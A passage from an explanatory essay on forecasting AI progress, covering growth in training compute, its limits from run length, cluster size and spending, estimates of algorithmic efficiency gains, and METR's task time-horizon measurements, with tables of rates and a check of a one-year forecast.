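| OpenAI's fifteen systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 3.3 times | 7.0 months |
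| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0 times | 5.2 months |

Including two versions of AlphaGo lowers the estimated growth rate of training compute after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Both used an unusual amount of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games, and a trend line that starts from such a high point is flatter. The starting point also matters when comparing just two models. Training compute grew about 5.4x a year from AlexNet to GPT-4, but only 2.4x a year from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4.

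OpenAI's error was not entirely due to ending its chart with AlphaGo Zero. By OpenAI's own rough estimate for Google's 2016 translation system, computing power had already grown about 11-fold a year between AlexNet and that system, so the fast early growth was real, though it later slowed.

Researchers probably used up slack in how many chips they used and how long they ran them. AlexNet ran on two chips, and by late 2016 Google was using 800 for four weeks to search for better network designs. That is 400 times as many chips running five times as long, while each chip was only about 2.7 times as fast. A laboratory that already owns a large cluster, or can rent one, can make this jump quickly, but only once. Epoch AI suggests this explanation, though it isn't confident about the cause, and adds that runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. The language models fit the same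 pattern. Their training compute grew almost tenfold a year while it was small compared with that of the largest AI systems, then slowed to about fivefold a year around 2020, when it had caught up.

This matters for Musk's argument because a quantity that is catching up looks like a very fast exponential until it has caught up. Epoch AI found strong statistical evidence that growth in training compute for the ten largest models slowed around 2018, and no support for continuing acceleration in that group. For notable models as a whole, a single exponential fitted about as well as anything else, though the data could not rule out some acceleration.

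The rate has apparently held since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The 90 percent interval for the annual factor is 4 to 6.

A forecaster could have done reasonably well with the slower growth rates. Starting from GPT-3 and multiplying by 4 to 5 a year, Epoch AI gets 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, which includes the estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch AI chose those rates in hindsight. With only the data available before GPT-3, a forecaster would have had to choose between 3.2 times a year (all notable models) and 6.9 (the largest ones), giving a range of about 0.8 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range still includes the GPT-4 estimate, and its ends are less than a factor of ten apart. However, the forecast covers less than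 three years, about half the period over which the 2018 trend line failed.

### More chips, longer runs and more money

Epoch AI has split the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 into physical factors. These factors multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
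| Longer training | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Multiplied together, these factors give growth of 3.6 times a year, a little below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measures directly. The figures differ because some models lack data on one or more of the factors. Developers may also be getting more useful work out of each chip, perhaps 10 percent more a year, but only 22 models have data on this.

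Growth in training compute is also the product of growth in spending per run and growth in the compute that a dollar buys. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. That cost includes energy, staff and the price of the hardware spread over its useful life. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. The two estimates cover different periods and models, so comparing them can't show that spending has accelerated. The newer estimate fits the rest of the data well, since multiplying 3.5 by the yearly growth in compute per dollar, roughly 1.5, gives compute growth of slightly over 5 times a year. On these numbers, spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth.

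In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list compute trends among the forecasting inputs that have real predictive value, because they follow from hardware economics. That reasoning holds for the 1.5 figure, but the 3.5 figure depends on how much companies are willing and able to spend, and nothing in chip engineering keeps it steady.

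### How long each part can keep growing

Training time will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. A developer that commits to one run for years misses the better chips and methods that appear in the meantime. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.8 times a year to about 3.4. At 1.4 times a year, a three-month run would become a twelve-month run in about four years, so this source of growth has only a few years left at most.

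Developers could make up for it by building larger clusters faster. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. The standard unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The record was 80,000 in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and by November 2026 the Colossus 2 site in Memphis had an estimated 1.5 million. The largest project Epoch AI mentions next is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing bigger opens first, the record will grow only about 2.2 times a year until then.

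Electric power at the largest site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while computing power doubles every seven. Chips that do 40 percent more computation per watt each year would account for about that difference. In a 2025 analysis quoted by Human Progress, Epoch AI said that the power and hardware cost of the leading supercomputer had been doubling every year, and that if this continued, the leading machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A training run can, however, use more computing power than any one site has. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in *GPT 4.5* that no single cluster had enough compute for that model, so the company trained it across several.

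Larger projects also take longer, with every tenfold increase in scale adding about a year between starting a project and releasing the product, as Epoch AI estimated in September 2025. If computing power grows 5 times a year, developers reach a new tenfold step every 17 months. If they kept starting projects that often but each step took a year longer to finish than the last, new steps would arrive every 29 months, and growth would drop to about 2.6 times a year. Uncertain returns would also slow growth, because investors would want to see what one generation earned before paying for the next.

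Spending sets the firmest limit on the growth of training compute, though labs will not reach that limit soon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4 times a year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation, so for now they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. If they started with 20 percent and their compute kept growing 4 times a year while the world's grew 3 times, they would have 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five.

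After that, they can grow only as fast as total chip production. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Even if it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, the same exception Carey made in 2018.

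Epoch AI's publications differ on when the slowdown will come. The September 2025 analysis expected it soon, while *Trends in AI* says the trends look set to continue through 2030. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's recent spending supports that conclusion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Growth in the largest training runs will very likely slow, probably within several years, but the experience of 2018 is a reason not to assume that the slowdown will come when money runs out.

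### Why the largest run became a weaker guide

Until 2024, the size of the largest training run was a good indicator of the state of AI. Each GPT model was about a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 in 2025 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

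OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the company's focus on post-training. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then train it further on narrower material and tasks (post-training). Post-training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. GPT-4.5 had also disappointed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

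OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Media reports collected by Epoch AI indicate that most of its 2024 compute went into experiments, rather than final training runs or serving users. Counting only the final run leaves out those experiments. It also leaves out the computing a finished model does when people use it, which has grown as models "think" for longer before they answer. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model, GPT-6, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned how to scale up post-training.

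Nobody outside the company can easily check whether it did. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest run it could name in 2026 was still Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training compute grew almost exactly 4 times a year. Another sixteen months of growth at 5 times a year would give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but this is only an extrapolation, because there are no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. The growth rate of 5 times a year since 2020 is well supported for the first five years but much less so for the latest.

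### Musk's tenfold claim

The total stock of AI chips is easier to track, because chip makers report their sales. DailyAI reported that Musk discussed this stock in April 2024, when he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that the computers dedicated to AI were growing at least tenfold a year, "if not every 6 to 9 months". Unlike the Shanghai remark, this one includes a measurable quantity and a growth rate.

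Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, and that the capacity added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024. This implies a total of roughly 6.7 million at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2023, so the total grew about twelvefold in two years, or 3.4 times a year. If it had grown tenfold a year from the end of 2023, it would have reached 170 million by the end of 2025. If it had grown tenfold every nine months, it would have reached about 800 million.

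Musk had some reason to think growth was that fast. In 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew at roughly 6 times a year, and he was speaking only a few months later. His own company was expanding unusually quickly too. He said xAI was training Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s and would need 100,000 for the next model, and by September 2024, five months later, its first Memphis site had that many. Over that period, xAI was growing faster than tenfold a year. But tenfold a year is very close to the rate OpenAI had measured in 2018, and as an estimate for the whole world in 2024, it was about as wrong as OpenAI's trend line had been for the largest training runs.

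New capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Sales are also uneven, so a single quarter can make growth look faster than it is. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, shipments would grow sixteenfold in a year.

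## Getting the same result from less computing power

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, and it doesn't measure how well the developer uses them. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers reach the same ability with less compute. It is probably the closest measurable equivalent of the software talent that Musk named in 2017 as his second exponential. Researchers often express it through effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If new methods need only a third of the operations to reach the same ability, a developer who adopts them triples its effective compute with the same chips.

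Growth in compute and growth in efficiency multiply. If compute grows 5 times a year and methods become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15 times a year and doubles about every three months. The combined rate stays constant if the two rates do, so effective compute does not accelerate. A thousandfold disagreement over how much computing AGI requires would then spread the estimated dates over about two and a half years, instead of a little over four with compute growth alone. The estimate for efficiency is much less certain than the one for compute.

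### Where the factor of three comes from

The first measurements were of image recognition. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, such results depend heavily on the level of performance chosen as the target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes new methods look unimportant. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so new methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

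Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, avoided relying on one target by fitting a formula to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation for how a language model's prediction error L falls as the model gets bigger and trains on more text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The researchers then assumed that better methods act like a larger model and a larger dataset, with both effects growing exponentially over time, and looked for the growth rates that best fitted the results. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold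 to 1.8-fold reduction each year. Growth in compute still contributed more to performance than better methods did.

This calculation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this problem is potentially devastating, since Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. When Epoch AI reran the calculation with updated data, the central estimate stayed at 3 times a year, but the 95 percent interval widened to between 1.5 and 64.

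### Newer models and higher estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a single score that combines many benchmarks, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b measures how good the methods are. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods and data. Only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, had enough data. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to the score. b is the part of the score that compute does not explain, and it rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year a fixed score took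 about one-sixth as much compute as the year before.

The three families give different values of k. The first two imply efficiency gains of 4 to 5 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20. Extra compute helped the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to methods. The authors could not explain the difference and doubted the higher number, but had no strong reason to leave it out. With statistical uncertainty included, their estimates range from 1 time a year, meaning no progress, to 50.

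Aaron Scher estimated even faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. For each benchmark score he studied, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new record for reaching that score with the least compute, then fitted a trend line to them. In the median trend, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. In an average that Scher weighted by judgement, it fell 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

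The individual lines range from a 2-fold fall to one of about 30,000-fold, which a commenter took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The steepest line covers only seven months of 2025, and without it the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25. The commenter also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the results, but withdrew that claim after Scher removed both and the average was still 44 and the median still 16. Scher expected about 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The commenter forecast a 13-fold fall for one score, which is not very far from Scher's estimate.

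### Catching up is easier than going first

Scher specified that he was measuring catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best ability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be observed directly, but measuring frontier progress requires knowing, for example, how well a 2012 method would have worked with a 2023 budget, and nobody ran that experiment.

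Catch-up is likely to be faster because later developers know that the goal is possible and may know roughly how the first developer reached it. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Anson Ho describes, kept 97 percent of the language model BERT's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and copying an existing model does not show how to build a better one.

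A catch-up rate is the right number for estimating how soon a small company could train something like today's best models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) addresses this question, citing published rates of 3 to 60 times a year in its discussion of whether governments could still restrict AI training. At 3 times a year, the compute needed takes more than six years to fall a thousandfold, while at 60 times a year it takes twenty months. But it would be a mistake to multiply Scher's 60 by 5 to get effective compute growth of 300 times a year, because that assumes the leading laboratory gains as much from new methods as those copying it.

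The estimates also differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 figure covers only pretraining, while the later ones include some of the gains from post-training. Newer models may also do well partly because developers tune them to the benchmarks, or because test questions have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models need less training compute to perform as well because they use more compute each time they answer, and none of these estimates includes that extra compute. Anson Ho's best guess, covering all training compute, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he says this guess could easily change.

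### Gains that exist only at large scale

If methods became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Anson Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models are in design. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which changes had produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 estimate implies between 2012 and 2023.

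The researchers began with ablation experiments, swapping out one part of a system at a time and measuring how much worse it got. Their test system was a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For each part, they compared how much compute the system needed to reach the same prediction error with the newer version and with the older one.

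| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Newer training procedure (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 times |
| Better encoding of word positions | 1.44 times |
| Newer activation function | 1.17 times |
| Simpler rescaling formula | 1.09 times |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05 times |

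The combined gain was smaller than these numbers suggest, because the improvements depend on one another. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the older LSTM design to the first Transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but a modern Transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Including published estimates for improvements the experiments could not test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

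Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, they found that the remaining error falls as a power of compute, C^(−α), where α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these rates, halving the remaining error takes about 1,700 times more compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times more with an LSTM. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows with scale. It was 8-fold at one error level in the experiments, 29-fold at a lower one, and about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017. A Transformer without its post-2017 improvements had an α of 0.089, so those improvements hardly changed how the design scales.

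The other change that matters more at large scale is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. An influential 2020 formula recommended too little text, and researchers corrected it in 2022 with the Chinchilla scaling law. The mistake had wasted much more compute in large models than in small ones.

At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. These multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which is within a factor of seven of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. In logarithmic terms, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the gain. With a budget of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold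 gain that Moore's law delivers in ten years.

The weak point is the extrapolation from small models. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and reaching 2023 budgets means extrapolating the results across roughly five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two values of α were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years tuning large Transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in every variation tested, so that conclusion is more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate.

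Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, algorithmic progress also has no single rate; it depends on which older design is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that invents nothing new and trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year, with more compute each time. The design includes mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text and makes training about twice as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, the developer's efficiency grows exponentially, by 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute. Its advantage over a Transformer without mixture of experts stays twofold, so progress by that measure is zero.

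### What happens if compute slows down

Multiplying 5 by 3 assumed that methods would keep improving at the same rate whatever happened to compute. If the gains from better methods depend on scale, slower growth in compute would shrink them too. The 63 percent figure is based on compute growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, which means the Transformer's advantage rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If compute growth fell to a factor of 2.6 a year, as it might if ever larger projects keep taking longer to finish, the measured gain from methods would drop from 63 to about 40 percent a year. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of 6.7. If compute stopped growing, this source of algorithmic progress would stop too, however many researchers were working on it.

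New inventions could make up for the loss, but a slowdown might make them harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look mediocre in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it would replace. A laboratory that could not afford the large experiment might reject the new method.

GPT-5 is a reason to doubt that methods depend on compute this much. It had a smaller training budget than GPT-4.5 but scores 0.56 higher on the combined scale, about as much as the best models usually gain in a year. Anson Ho thinks better data explains recent progress of this kind more easily than scale does. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and model-generated training material, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. If he is right, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for much of what these studies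 measure, and progress could continue for a while on fixed budgets, although better data might help large models more than small ones.

How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods matters little for forecasting while both keep growing at their old rates. The *Rosetta Stone* paper finds that the best scores rise by 0.55 a year, and a forecaster can extend that line without knowing what causes it. The split matters once growth in compute slows. On the paper's central estimate, better methods alone would add about 0.3 a year if compute stayed fixed, so progress would slow by almost half. But the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5, which means progress could almost stop or barely slow. The calculation also assumes that the gains from better methods don't depend on how much compute is used.

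### The price of a fixed ability

Prices offer a partial check, because companies publish what they charge for using a model but often keep its training compute secret. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares two sets of measurements that seem to contradict each other. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In an MIT study of prices, Gundlach and three co-authors attribute a fall of only about 3-fold a year to better methods.

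The larger figures track the prices customers pay, which also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. The MIT study removed a hardware gain of about 1.3 times a year and, to limit the effect of competition on prices, looked only at models that anyone may download and run. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the remaining gain was 3.2 times a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

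Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. A small model that trains for much longer, or learns from a larger one, can match a bigger model at a lower price per answer. According to Tadepalli, using ten to a hundred times more compute in training cuts the cost of each run about tenfold. This lowers prices but makes training less efficient, so falling prices don't show that compute requirements are falling.

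The MIT study, *The price of progress*, gives a halving time of about seven and a half months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it next to the 8 months from the 2024 estimate and the 6 months implied by a 2025 guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. The agreement between the three numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess and, of the other two, one covers training and the other use, in different years. Still, they make it less likely that gains of 60 times a year are normal.

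### Has the rate risen?

The table orders the estimates by the years they cover. The ranges are not all of the same kind, and some are much wider than others.

| Years covered | What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2019 | matching AlexNet at image recognition | 1.7 times | – |
| 2012–2023 | pretraining of language models, from test results | 2.8 times | 1.5–64 |
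| 2012–2023 | pretraining of language models, from experiments | 2.1 times | 1.8–2.6 |
| up to 2025 | reaching a combined benchmark score | 6 times | 1–50 |
| 2023–2025 | catching up with an earlier score | 16 to 57 times | 2–200 |
| 2024–2025 | running open models, net of hardware | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |

The estimates rise steeply across the first, second, fourth and fifth rows, but that doesn't show that algorithmic progress has accelerated. The rows differ in subject, in how much of the training they cover and in whether they measure catch-up, and any of these differences could produce the rise. The ranges of all the language-model estimates also overlap. Measurements this rough could easily miss an increase from 3 times a year to 10, which would more than double the growth rate.

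A fair test would apply one method to two periods. Scher came closest by repeating his analysis with only the models released since July 2024. The median was 17-fold a year instead of 16-fold, and the weighted average was about 71-fold instead of 57-fold. This shows no clear acceleration, but the shorter period lies inside the longer one, so the two results were likely to be similar anyway.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper finds signs that the best models began improving about twice as fast in April 2024. That result measures what models can do and doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so better methods are a natural explanation, and reasoning models arrived later that year. Anson Ho also thinks efficiency may have improved faster since post-training became important, though he is unsure of the earlier rate.

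The switch to reasoning models may instead have been a one-off gain. Epoch AI, in an analysis that Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated that it was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At the old rate of 3 times a year, that is about two years of progress at once, which would look like acceleration in any short series. The Transformer was a similar jump. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it supplied 72 percent of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, so a smooth curve through those years mostly reflects one invention and the growing budgets spent on using it. Forecasters can extrapolate the budgets, but they can't use the curve to predict when the next invention of that size will come.

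## The length of the tasks AI can complete

Computing power and better methods are inputs, but Musk's argument also depends on AI ability tracking computing power, and testing that requires a measure of what models can do. Most benchmarks give a percentage score, which is of little use once the best models get close to 100. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead measures ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Horizons can grow from seconds to weeks, so one chart can cover models from 2019 to 2026.

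A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### How METR turns test results into minutes

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes about eight hours.

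METR first paid professionals with an average of five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

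The last step fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

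Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five gives a β of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is not measured independently, though. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, a lead author at METR pointed out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because two numbers have to describe the whole curve (METR, 2026).

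The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From three minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The table gives 50% horizons on the enlarged suite. OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

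| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
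| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The Mythos interval comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from a March analysis by METR (2026), which also explains a mistake that affects every earlier row. Until 3 March, the fitting program included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated their horizons. Removing it cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Only the last two rows include the correction, so the recent rise is probably a little larger than the table shows.

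The intervals are wide mainly because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so a different selection of tasks would have given different values. But an easier selection would raise every model's horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single value. METR took the same view in its January note, saying that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the last record.

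### Why a later start gives a faster trend

METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's January 2026 update gives several newer figures, which depend on the first year included and the set of tasks.

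| First year in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the enlarged suite, so the 196.5-day figure uses their old values.)

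If growth had been steady, all three rows would agree apart from noise. A line fitted from 2019 averages slow years with fast ones, and each later start drops more of the slow years. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 and doubled about every seven months until GPT-4 in March 2023. It then barely grew for 14 months, reaching only 5 minutes with GPT-4o. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it doubled every 80 days.

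A fit that begins in 2024 therefore starts at the end of a pause and partly measures catching up. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days from GPT-4 onwards, it would have reached 38 minutes by February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was higher, at 60 minutes, but 38 is well inside its interval. Two months later, the same trend would have given 45 minutes, but o3 reached 121, and the lower end of its interval was 74. Kwa and colleagues also found o3 significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). So although the 89-day figure describes the period since 2024, the horizon did not clearly rise above the earlier trend until spring 2025.

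### A one-year forecast, checked

The 207-day doubling time can be tested on a model that came out after METR had estimated it. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 1.67 doublings. From 60 minutes, the forecast is

60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes

or 3.2 hours. METR measured almost 12. On the old trend, a horizon of that length would have arrived in March 2027, so the forecast was about 13 months late on an interval of less than a year. Without the March correction, the measured value could have been as high as 15 hours and the miss larger still.

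Starting from o3 instead gives 5.4 hours, still less than half the measured value. Kwa and colleagues also fitted a line to the 2024 models alone and found a doubling time of 143 days. That line predicts 5.3 hours from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.4 from o3, so a forecast based on the shorter and noisier record would have been closer. They had little confidence in the recent trend because it was based on only seven leading models.

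The measured 12 hours is uncertain, and METR's March analysis tried many other reasonable ways to calculate it. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the human times lowers it to 7 hours 38 minutes, and doing both lowers it to about 5 hours 20 minutes. The lowest result from any combination was 5 hours 9 minutes.

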